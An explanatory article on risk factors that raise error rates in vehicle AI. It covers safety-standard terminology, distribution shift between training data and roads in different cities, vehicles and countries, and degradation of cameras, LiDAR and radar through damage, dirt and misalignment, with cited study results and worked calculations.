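# Risk factors that degrade AI-based systems in vehicles, and how they are identified

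## How learned driving functions work, and what counts as a risk factor

A learned function is a vehicle function, such as pedestrian detection or path planning, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a trained model. A risk factor is a condition of the sensors, the surroundings or the data that raises a learned function's error rate. Fog is a risk factor for a camera-based pedestrian detector because the detector misses more pedestrians in fog than in clear air. A misaligned camera can also be a risk factor, as can a city whose streets look unlike those in the training images. Some engineers call risk factors "influencing factors" or "noise factors".

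Ordinary cars already use learned functions. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to recognise an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires these systems on all new light vehicles by September 2029. They must respond to pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency now proposes moving the deadline to September 2031.

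The more automated a driving system is, the more heavily it depends on learned functions. The industry defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver monitors the road and can correct the system's errors. From Level 3 upward, the system monitors the road, although at Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over.

### From light to brakes

A car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres a second) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 50 metres ahead. Light from the pedestrian passes through the windscreen and the camera lens onto an image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell converts the light it collects during a short exposure into a number, and a processor turns the grid of numbers into an image. If the camera delivers 20 images (frames) a second, the car advances one metre between frames.

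A neural network then searches each frame for objects. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, divide this work into low-level perception, which picks out edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception, which combines them into recognised objects and an interpretation of the scene. The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the network's parameters until its outputs matched a large set of labelled examples. Those parameters determine the result, rather than a programmer's rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

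A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates the pedestrian's position and speed. A prediction module estimates where the pedestrian may go next, a planning module chooses a response, and a controller sends the command to the brakes.

Each of these modules can err, but some errors are harder to recognise than others. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that engineers can check perception against ground truth, a record of what was really there. Prediction has no such record, because several futures may be plausible at once. Ruling out a turn that another vehicle could well make would be a prediction error. For planning, engineers can only judge the quality of the chosen action or its distance from a desired policy. An error in one module can also cause errors in later ones. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the prediction module cannot predict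 their path and the planner will not brake for them.

Many vehicles therefore add radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified design, camera, radar and LiDAR each feed a separate channel. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking when an object in the lane comes closer than a safety distance that grows with speed. The car brakes when at least two of the three channels request it, so an error in one channel alone can neither prevent braking nor cause it.

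An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with a single network. Developers train it on sensor data paired with driving behaviour, often recordings of human drivers, and it outputs a path or a steering and braking command. It does not have to produce a box around the pedestrian, although many designs add one as an extra output. Engineers can count missed pedestrians when the modules are separate, but with a purely end-to-end model they see only the resulting driving. A risk factor then appears as late braking or a worse path, and it is harder to tell whether fog degraded the perception or the planning.

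### Misses, false alarms and their timing

A false negative is a real object that the detector misses. A false positive is a reported object that does not exist. The balance between them depends on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. Two ratios summarise the outcome:

- Precision is the share of reported objects that are real: true detections divided by all detections.
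- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports: true detections divided by all real objects. The miss rate is one minus recall.

Suppose one set of test images shows 100 pedestrians in clear air and a second set shows another 100 in fog. The figures in this example are invented.

| Conditions and threshold | Found | Missed | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
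| Clear air, 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 90% |
| Clear air, 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 94% | 80% |
| Fog, 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% | 60% |

Raising the threshold in clear air removes 25 false positives but adds 10 misses. False positives are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In fog, with the threshold back at 0.5, precision is the same as in clear air, but the miss rate is four times as high. A developer who tracked only precision would conclude that fog had no effect. Overall accuracy would be even less useful, because an image contains countless places without a pedestrian and almost any detector classifies nearly all of them correctly.

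These ratios treat every frame alike, but the timing of the misses matters a great deal on the road. The car in the example, travelling at 72 km/h, needs 25 metres to stop under full braking at 8 metres per second squared. The pedestrian is 50 metres away, which leaves a margin of 25 metres if the brakes act at once, and each missed frame uses up one metre of it. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 35 consecutive frames, braking begins at 15 metres and the car hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define dangerous errors as patterns over time, for example the total duration of missed detection during an approach, regardless of whether the misses come in one stretch or several.

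When testing, Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor channel locates an obstacle accurately enough. They do not grade detection as pass or fail at a fixed distance, because a late detection may still prevent a collision at low speed or make it less severe.

### From condition to harm

Most of the vocabulary for tracing an accident to its causes comes from ISO 21448, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022. Its central distinction is between things that break and things that work as built but are still not good enough.

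A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, applies the term to hardware and software and includes faults that come and go. Dead pixels and software errors are both faults. A functional insufficiency is a specification gap or performance limit that can cause hazardous behaviour even though nothing is broken. ISO (2022) gives a sensor's limited perception range as an example of a performance limit. Its example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot handle because the specification omits it.

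An insufficiency does no damage until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's limited perception accuracy.

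For the pedestrian in the lane, the full chain runs like this:

1. Fog lowers the contrast between the pedestrian and the background. This is the triggering condition, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima would count the pedestrian as part of it, since without an object there is nothing to miss.
2. The condition activates an insufficiency of the detector, namely its poor performance at low contrast.
3. The detector reports no pedestrian. ISO's term for this is an output insufficiency.
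4. The car does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle.
5. That behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Because a pedestrian is in the lane, it becomes a hazardous event.
6. Harm follows unless somebody regains control, for instance because the driver brakes or the pedestrian jumps clear.

The chain of causes can stop at any step before it leads to unsafe driving. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but resembles nothing in the network's training data. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it will behave correctly if the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping. The insufficiency comes from the data and is an example of distribution shift, a difference between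 the statistical make-up of the data a model was trained or tested on and that of the data it meets in use.

"Triggering condition" and "risk factor" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. A triggering condition belongs to a particular scenario and contributes to hazardous behaviour there. A risk factor is statistical. Fog, for example, raises the miss rate even if most drives through it end safely. Fog can also be light or dense, and Werling and colleagues prefer the term "influence factor" because they do not want to restrict their models to conditions that are simply present or absent. A fault such as a cluster of dead pixels can also be a risk factor, since it too raises the miss rate.

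The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which developers design a driving system to work, such as road type, weather, time of day, speed and traffic. Werling and colleagues outline an ODD for a traffic jam system that includes German highways at speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night and in tunnels, but excludes rain and construction sites. Night is within this ODD but may still raise a camera's error rate, so staying within the ODD does not remove risk factors. Excluding rain helps only if the car detects the rain. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hands-off driving feature whose perception system incorrectly determines that the ODD conditions are met. The feature then switches on, and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road that still needs manual steering.

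### What the three standards cover

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its methods depend on developers being able to find and remove errors. Werling and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for perception. Suppose the system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre. Intensive testing will always find violations, and repairs cannot reduce their probability to zero.

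ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms, and from foreseeable misuse. ISO has listed the standard as awaiting revision since October 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the AI elements themselves, with a focus on machine learning. Its scope, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in those elements. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note that the document assumes safety requirements for the whole system are already finished. It does not explain how to derive an acceptable error rate for one detector from those requirements. Werling and colleagues find the same gap in ISO 21448, which recommends this step for Level 3 and above but is vague about the method.

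Deliberate attacks are a separate problem, which ISO assigns to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

### Where the categories blur

Several everyday conditions fit these definitions badly, including the pothole, an example from Werling and colleagues. ISO 26262 starts from the item definition, a description of what the system should do, and looks for deviations from it. If that description requires the car to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, a failure to slow down is a malfunction and the standard applies. If the description never mentions road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a deviation, so the analysis produces no safety requirement. Under ISO 21448, the omission would be an insufficiency of specification. The pothole is also a risk factor for an object detector if the jolt blurs the camera image and the detector misses more objects. It is not a risk factor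 for pothole recognition if the car has no such function, because there is no error rate to raise. Better training data would not help in that case until somebody changed the specification.

Distance raises the miss rate because a distant pedestrian covers fewer pixels. This is a normal situation, since almost every pedestrian a car approaches was far away a few seconds earlier. Distance is still a risk factor, because the definition requires only that the error rate rises. How much the extra misses matter depends on the stopping distance. At 72 km/h, a miss at 100 metres does no harm if reliable detection begins at 50 metres, because the car can still stop in time.

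Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that road friction affects whether a lack of braking leads to harm but does not change the camera's input. A slippery road is therefore not a risk factor for a pedestrian detector, although it makes each missed pedestrian more dangerous. It may well be a risk factor for a learned controller that must judge how hard to brake.

Dirt on a lens is the most contested case, because how it is classified affects who must deal with it. Mud is an abnormal condition that can stop the camera from doing its job, which matches the definition of a fault. But the camera is intact and the mud comes from the road, which suggests an outside condition like fog. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice and a departure from the ODD as examples of situations that call for a response from the driver, and does not label the ice a fault. NHTSA's braking rule, by contrast, counts a loss of performance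 caused solely by a sensor obstruction as a malfunction that the system must detect and report to the driver.

ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies in general could be considered systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they call for different measures. Werling and colleagues accept that the measures differ but consider the double framework burdensome for Level 3 systems, where it duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility between the teams applying each standard. For example, each team might assume that the other is testing for a dirty lens. Engineers who treat dirt as a risk factor can compare the detector's miss rate with a clean and a dirty lens before anyone decides which standard governs the remedy.

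## Distribution shift between training data and the road

No developer can collect training data that exactly matches the mix of conditions on the roads where the car will drive. A stop sign that resembles nothing in the training data is an extreme case of this mismatch. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's research centre, raises the concern that datasets may not reflect Europe's multilingual signs, narrow roads and driving rules, because much of the development takes place in the United States and China.

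### How the data can differ

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as the positions of the pedestrians in the image. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. Distribution shift means that the data the vehicle encounters in use follow a different distribution, P_use(x, y).

A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

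P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Each type of shift changes one of these factors:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A detector trained in Boston receives images with Singapore's buildings and vegetation in them, but what counts as a pedestrian has not changed.
- When class frequencies shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A car may move to a district with five times as many cyclists, who look just like the cyclists in the training data. A detector that learned to expect few cyclists may score doubtful shapes too low, and a confidence threshold tuned on the old data may no longer suit.
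- When the correct answer shifts, P(y | x) changes. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GeoDrive-Bench*, give the example of turning right at a red light, which Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore generally prohibit and which China and the United States allow under most conditions. The same image of a red light and an empty junction calls for different actions.

Moving a car to another country can bring all of these changes at once. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) models a city as a distribution over pieces of its map, including which side of the road people drive on, and over the traffic scenes that arise on each piece.

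Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data, but how much harm it does also depends on the model. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2025), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists "domain shift" and "generalization" as separate properties of camera perception. Generalisation is a model's ability to work on data outside its training set, so one model may cope with a shift that makes another perform much worse.

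### Why a test score does not carry over

A measured error rate is an average over test examples. With enough independent examples, it approaches the model's expected error on the distribution they came from, but this does not guarantee a similar error rate on a different distribution. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, observe that the assumption of identically distributed training and test data "rarely holds in practice".

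For a model whose error varies with conditions, the overall error is a weighted sum:

overall error = sum over conditions of (share of the condition × error in it)

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in rain (invented figures). If 5% of pedestrians appear in rain, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. If that share rises to 30%, the miss rate becomes 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.4%. The model is unchanged, so a developer who repeated the original test would still measure 2.4%.

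The shares must be counted in the same unit as the errors, which here is pedestrians rather than hours of driving, because fewer people may be out walking when it rains. The calculation also assumes that the error within each condition stays the same. If the test data contained drizzle and the car now drives through tropical downpours, the 10% is wrong too. A condition missing from the test data has no measured error, so its term in the sum is unknown.

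### Early results across countries and sensors

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained LiDAR-based car detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds into one number from 0 to 100. A detection counted only if the volume shared by the predicted box and the true box was more than 70% of their combined volume.

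A detector trained on Waymo's American dataset scored 85.3 on nearby, unobstructed cars in that dataset, while the same type of detector trained on KITTI, a German dataset, scored 11.9 on the same cars. When tested on KITTI, the detector trained on KITTI scored 82.5 and the one trained on Waymo scored 13.1.

The detectors had found most of these cars but misjudged their size. When the overlap requirement on KITTI was relaxed to below 40%, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The best-selling vehicle was a pickup truck about five metres long in the United States and a four-metre compact car in Germany. Replacing the predicted sizes with the true ones raised the German detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1. Enlarging the cars in the German training scenes to the average American size and continuing training was more practical, and raised the score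 to 53.3.

The difference in car size is only partly covariate shift, because the correct answer for the same input also changes. LiDAR measures only the sides of a car that face the sensor, and the detector has to estimate the rest from patterns in its training data. The same points on a rear bumper therefore correspond to a longer box in America than in Germany. The 70% requirement may also overstate how much the result matters for safety, because an emergency braking system can often work without the exact length of the car ahead.

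These comparisons do not isolate the effect of country, because each dataset was also recorded with different LiDAR equipment. Waymo has about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. KITTI was published in 2012 and the other four in 2019, so the gap between KITTI and Waymo combines changes in country and sensor with several years of new car models. To measure the effect of time alone, researchers would have to repeat the same routes with the same sensors in different years.

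### Recent results across cities

nuScenes makes a cleaner comparison possible, because its vehicles carried the same set of sensors in both cities. The standard split mixes the cities in training and testing, which hides any loss between them. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, therefore trained models on Singapore alone and tested them in Boston. Compared with training on both cities, average precision in object detection fell from 16.5 to 10.2, and the score for labelling the road layout fell from 76.0 to 43.5. The collision rate of planned paths rose from 0.37% to 0.44%. The Singapore models also had less than half as much training data, but that explains only part of the loss. With synthetic images in Boston's style and just a fifth of the real Singapore data, detection still reached 11.2.

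Results for end-to-end models vary widely. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained in Boston on roads in Singapore, and the reverse. It measured path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took over the next three seconds. The planners differed in the network that processes the images and in its pretraining, the general training it receives before it learns to drive. One network, Swin, was pretrained on labelled photographs. The other networks in the table were pretrained with I-JEPA, a self-supervised method in which the network learns, without labels, to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. With the study's other two self-supervised methods, DINOv2 and MAE, every version trained in Boston and tested in Singapore had a path error of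 at least 3.5 metres.

| Image network and pretraining | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | 0.60 m | 5.86 m | 0.87 m | 1.11 m |
| Large I-JEPA, general photographs | 0.59 m | 3.61 m | 0.73 m | 5.60 m |
| Small I-JEPA, wide driving images | 0.79 m | 0.95 m | 2.50 m | 3.50 m |
| Small I-JEPA, square driving images | 0.63 m | 3.93 m | 0.73 m | 0.62 m |

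With Swin, training in Boston and testing in Singapore raised the path error almost tenfold and the collision rate from 0.32% to 6.19%. Pretraining on wide driving images nearly removed this loss, and pretraining on square ones removed the loss from Singapore to Boston, but no network in the study had a low error in both directions. Each figure comes from a single training run with about two hours of driving per city, so some of the differences may be chance. The driving images also came from nuScenes, so the pretraining may have included unlabelled pictures of the test city. In a second benchmark with four cities and simulated driving, self-supervised pretraining improved results by only around 4%.

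Fang and colleagues found a smaller performance loss for the same pair of cities. Their Boston-trained planner, SparseDrive, had a path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, roughly double. The collision rate ranged from 0.10% to 0.51% across the Singapore districts. The loss measured for one planner in one district is therefore a poor guide to the loss for another planner or in another district.

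Some methods reduce the performance loss without labelled data from the new city. Fang and colleagues adjusted a small share of the model's parameters during driving, partly by comparing the car's planned position with the one it reached. This recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy. *RoCA* (2025) describes an additional module for end-to-end planners that lowers the error before any adaptation. A Boston-trained planner with the module had a collision rate of 0.21% in Singapore, less than half the rate without it.

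Differences in road layout also degrade performance, so better image processing alone cannot close the gap. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues gave their planner the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges instead of camera images. After training to imitate Boston drivers, it reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenes. A planner trained the same way on Singapore drivers succeeded in 55%, so most of the Boston planner's failures came from the weakness of imitation with 3,200 training scenes, and about 13 percentage points came from the change of city. The Boston planner left the road in 36% of the Singapore scenes and collided in about 4%. In a simulated Boston scene, a planner trained on Singapore drivers kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on. When the Boston planner practised in a simulator built from Singapore's map, without recordings of local drivers, its success rate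 rose to between 87% and 94%. The same practice on Boston's map helped much less.

### New vehicles and local rules

A change of vehicle can change the correct driving command even on a familiar road, since a long truck must be steered differently from a small car in the same bend. In the simulations of *MVAdapt* (2026), an end-to-end model averaged a driving score of 19 out of 100 when moved unchanged to unfamiliar vehicles. A version that also received each vehicle's physical properties averaged above 60, but scored only 30 with an especially unusual truck.

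Even vision-language models, which learn from very large collections of images and text, can misinterpret road scenes from some countries. Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about road scenes from six countries. Qwen2.5-VL answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. A typical difficulty was the Japanese stop sign, an inverted triangle. When the prompt contained the relevant rule, accuracy on the Japanese questions rose to 82.4%, which suggests that the model had recognised much of what was in the images but lacked the local rules needed to interpret it. Prompts with the wrong rule lowered accuracy, so a car that relied on this remedy would have to identify which country it was in. The test excluded closed models and did not measure driving.

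Policies trained with the help of such models also transfer poorly in simulated driving. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared three policies in four simulated towns that they had not trained in, and the best completed 14.3% of its tasks. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) suggests one reason why large pretrained image networks have a mixed record. These networks generalise better to unseen scenes, but they also retain details of sky, vegetation and buildings, which a planner can learn to rely on instead of the road. Pretraining has narrowed the gap in some tests and directions but has not closed it.

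More varied training data may also help, although the evidence is thin. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared two models, each trained on 63,000 scenarios, by testing them in Miami and Austin. The model trained on more varied data had 16.5% lower prediction error. However, its training data included scenarios from Miami and Austin, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of training on the test cities.

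### Shift without loss, and loss without shift

Distribution shift can degrade a detector even when its score rises on the new data. In experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 21.2 on that dataset and 30.8 on Waymo, for cars up to 70 metres away. The score probably rose because Waymo's denser LiDAR made the cars easier to detect. But a detector trained on Waymo scored 67.9 on the same data, and the loss from the shift is visible only when the two detectors are compared.

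Other shifts appear harmless. The planner pretrained on square driving images had a path error of 0.62 metres when it moved from Singapore to Boston, compared with 0.63 metres for its Boston-trained counterpart. The change of city still meets the definition of a distribution shift, but it is not a risk factor for this planner because the error did not rise. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs might nevertheless raise alarms throughout Boston.

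Distant objects are common in both training and use, but the Waymo-trained detector's score on Waymo still fell from 87.2 for cars within 30 metres to 41.1 for cars between 50 and 70 metres away. A distant car returns few LiDAR points, and several boxes may fit them equally well. The problem is more extreme for a pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van, because a camera receives no light from the hidden part of the body. More training examples can improve the model's predictions in these cases but cannot restore the missing information.

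### Which risk factors the concept covers

Distribution shift includes new cities, traffic rules, vehicles and sensors, as well as seasonal changes in the weather. It also includes many faults, since images from a misaligned camera differ from those in the training data. It does not include distance and occlusion when these are as common in training as in use, or events that are equally rare in both. If an overturned lorry appears in one frame in a million both on the road and in the dataset, there is no shift, but the model may have too few examples to learn from.

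Fog and darkness can cause a distribution shift if they are missing from the training data, but they can also degrade perception when the data covers them well. Fog, for example, still lowers contrast. Developers can separate the two effects by training a second model with plenty of data from the condition and comparing both models under that condition. For cars 50 to 70 metres away in Waymo's data, the detector trained on German data scored 12.0 and the one trained on Waymo data scored 41.1, so suitable data recovered 29 points. The second detector still scored 46 points lower than at close range, and closing that gap would require other measures, such as a denser LiDAR or a lower speed.

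## Degradation of cameras, LiDAR and radar

A denser LiDAR improves detection at long range only while it stays clean and keeps pointing in the right direction. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed how cameras, LiDAR and radar degrade and sorted the causes into five origins:

| Origin | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Part of the sensor wears out or breaks | A laser loses power |
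| Environmental | Something outside the sensor blocks or disturbs the signal | Mud covers a radar |
| Calibration | The stored data on a sensor's position or optics no longer match reality | A camera turns in its mount |
| Software | The sensor's own firmware corrupts or delays the data | Frames arrive late |
| Synergistic | Two or more causes interact | A cracked lens lets in moisture |

Possenti and colleagues call all of these "faults", even those, such as mud, that do not damage the sensor. In their scheme, hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, environmental faults fall mainly under ISO 21448, and synergistic faults fall under both. Dirt on a lens, the contested case, therefore comes under ISO 21448. Some categories overlap, so heat is a hardware cause when it deforms a sensor's housing and a calibration cause when it slowly shifts the alignment.

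### Hardware: cracked lenses, weak lasers and lost gain

A crack in a camera lens scatters light, which adds streaks and blur to the image. A detector may then miss a pedestrian behind them. Wan, Keen and colleagues (*VALISENS*, 2025) measured this effect with real lenses in road tests in Germany. Their detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over object types) was 65 with a clear lens and 54 with a broken one. They had only 50 to 60 samples per condition, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

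Dead pixels leave dark or bright dots that stay in the same place in every image. A single dot rarely matters, but a small cluster can hide much of the body of a pedestrian 100 metres away until the pedestrian moves to another part of the image. At that distance, a pedestrian is only about seven pixels wide in the image from a five-megapixel camera with an 81-degree view.

A LiDAR's laser diodes lose power as they age. Weaker pulses produce weaker echoes, and the receiver discards any echo that does not stand out from its noise. For a surface larger than the laser spot, echo strength falls with the square of the distance, so a laser at half its original power reaches only about 71% as far (1/√2). Distant and dark objects disappear from the point cloud first, and the object detector reports them late or not at all. A worn photodetector also adds false points, which can lead to false positives.

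Radar has few moving parts, but its electronics can degrade. A low-noise amplifier strengthens the faint echo before it is processed. If the amplifier loses gain, weak echoes may become indistinguishable from noise. The power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads on the way to the target and again on the way back. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (Kang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to show that a loss of 12 decibels, a factor of about 16, halves the detection range. Pedestrians reflect little of the radar signal, so they are among the first targets that the radar fails to detect.

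It is uncertain whether ordinary ageing causes losses this large. Wan and colleagues put cameras through the temperature cycles of an automotive ageing test and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration. Kettelgerdes (2023) describes a test bench that tracks a LiDAR's laser power, dead pixels and calibration through similar cycles. Both tests measure the sensor's condition. Researchers would have to run a detector on data from old sensors to find out how many more pedestrians it misses after ten years of sensor wear.

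### Environmental: dirt, water and ice on the surface

Fog, rain and snow in the air are also environmental causes, but mud or ice on a sensor can remain after the weather clears. On a camera, the mud or ice blocks or blurs the same region of every image. When Wan and colleagues covered part of a lens with a leaf, mean average precision fell from 65 to 28, a much larger drop than with the broken lens.

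LiDAR pulses pass through the sensor's cover on the way out and again on the way back. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports that one day of driving through muddy puddles in Nevada left a car's front LiDAR almost blind. When the researchers later recreated this state by spreading mud on the cover, the number of points on a flat target 1.5 metres square fell by up to 99.9%.

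Some contamination is harder to see than a layer of mud. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* cites earlier studies in which tiny droplets of dew blinded a LiDAR completely, while larger drops only reduced the number of points on the target. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* lists slower changes to the sensor's cover, such as water absorption and chemical changes from years of ultraviolet light.

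Radar works well in poor visibility, but wet mud weakens its signal badly. Kang and colleagues, from Halmstad University and Volvo, tested this by placing a plastic plate covered with two millimetres of mud in front of a radar. At 77 gigahertz, the echo from a simulated target fell from 58.3 decibels with a clean plate to 41.8 with fresh mud. After the mud spent ten minutes drying in an oven, the echo recovered to 51.3 decibels.

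By the fourth-power rule, a drop of 16.5 decibels cuts the detection range to about 39% of normal. The true loss may be greater. In a one-way measurement, the same kind of mud weakened the signal by 16 decibels, which implies a loss of about 32 decibels for the round trip and a range of only 16% of normal. Dry dust weakened the signal by at most 3 decibels in one direction, so the water in the mud causes most of the loss.

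These tests compare a few fixed states, whereas dirt builds up gradually during driving. Relating the amount of dirt to the miss rate requires a consistent measure of dirt, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that annotators may assign different levels to the same obstruction.

### Calibration: when a sensor turns

To combine data from a camera and a LiDAR, software needs the sensors' position and orientation relative to each other, called the extrinsic parameters. Intrinsic parameters, such as a camera's focal length, describe the sensor itself. If a sensor moves after calibration, the software keeps using the old extrinsic values.

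*RLCNet* (2025) lists vibration, temperature changes and minor collisions as causes of such movement. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a deformation of a sensor's support that is too small to see can shift the sensor's field of view, and a heavy load or low tyre pressure can also change what the sensors perceive. Radar often sits behind a bumper, and *Contributions to Unsupervised Online Misalignment Detection and Bumper Error Compensation* (Bobaru, Nafornita and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bumper also affects the angles the radar measures.

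Even a small rotation displaces distant objects noticeably. If a sensor has turned sideways by a certain angle, the error in an object's position is:

sideways error = distance × tangent of the angle

The tangent of 0.5 degrees is 0.0087, so a rotation of that size causes an error of 50 × 0.0087 = 0.44 metres at 50 metres and 0.87 metres at 100 metres.

| Rotation | Error at 50 m | Error at 100 m |
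|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.09 m | 0.17 m |
| 0.5° | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 2° | 1.75 m | 3.49 m |

Burza (2024), in *Overview of Radar Alignment Methods and Analysis of Radar Misalignment's Impact*, calculates how far out of alignment a radar must be before an object in the middle of a lane appears to be in the next one. For a lane 3.75 metres wide, the angle is 2.1 degrees at 50 metres and 1.1 degrees at 100 metres. If the misalignment is larger, a car may fail to brake for a stationary vehicle in its own lane, or brake for one in the next lane.

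Smaller rotations already cause problems when a network combines camera and LiDAR data. An error of 0.44 metres is roughly the width of a pedestrian, so the LiDAR points from the pedestrian 50 metres ahead would land on the background beside them in the image. The network would then receive the pedestrian's depth attached to the background instead of to the pedestrian.

Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the consequences at Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries. They rotated recorded LiDAR data by random angles of up to one degree about each axis. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

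F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score of the SpotNet detector fell from 0.804 to 0.360 for vehicles 200 to 300 metres away, and from 0.734 to 0.250 for vehicles 300 to 400 metres away. SpotNet is especially sensitive because it uses LiDAR points as anchors for its detections.

At short range the loss was much smaller. On Waymo's data, rotations of up to five degrees lowered SpotNet's score for finding vehicles in the camera image only from 0.693 to 0.640. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similarly mild effect for another fusion detector, which kept 96.7% of its performance after a simulated camera rotation of 0.5 degrees, an amount of drift the paper describes as realistic in deployed vehicles. The same drift may therefore matter little to a slow city car but a great deal to a loaded lorry, which needs reliable vision several hundred metres ahead.

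Tilting a radar up or down can also shorten its range, because its beam is vertically narrow. For one antenna design, Burza calculated that a 10-degree tilt reduces the range at which the radar detects an adult man from 35–47 metres to 18–27 metres, depending on how he stands. A car travelling at 72 km/h needs 25 metres to stop, so in many cases the radar would detect him too late. A tilt this large is more likely to result from a collision or careless repair than from normal wear.

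Vibration also moves a sensor while the car is driving. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, a real LiDAR tracked a car ahead on a country road, and the measured height of that car's centre varied with a standard deviation of 0.24 metres. Some of this variation may have come from the car ahead bouncing on the road.

Slow drift is harder to notice than a sudden shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera turns by 0.01 degrees a week. After a year the error at 100 metres is about 0.9 metres, but the change between consecutive drives is too small to notice. The image remains sharp and the LiDAR still delivers a dense point cloud, so checking each sensor separately does not reveal the drift.

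Even the data that engineers use as a reference can be misaligned. Xia and colleagues trained a second model on deliberately misaligned data, and it unexpectedly also did better on test data that they believed to be well aligned. They investigated and found unnoticed misalignment in their hand-picked dataset.

### Software: frozen frames and clocks out of step

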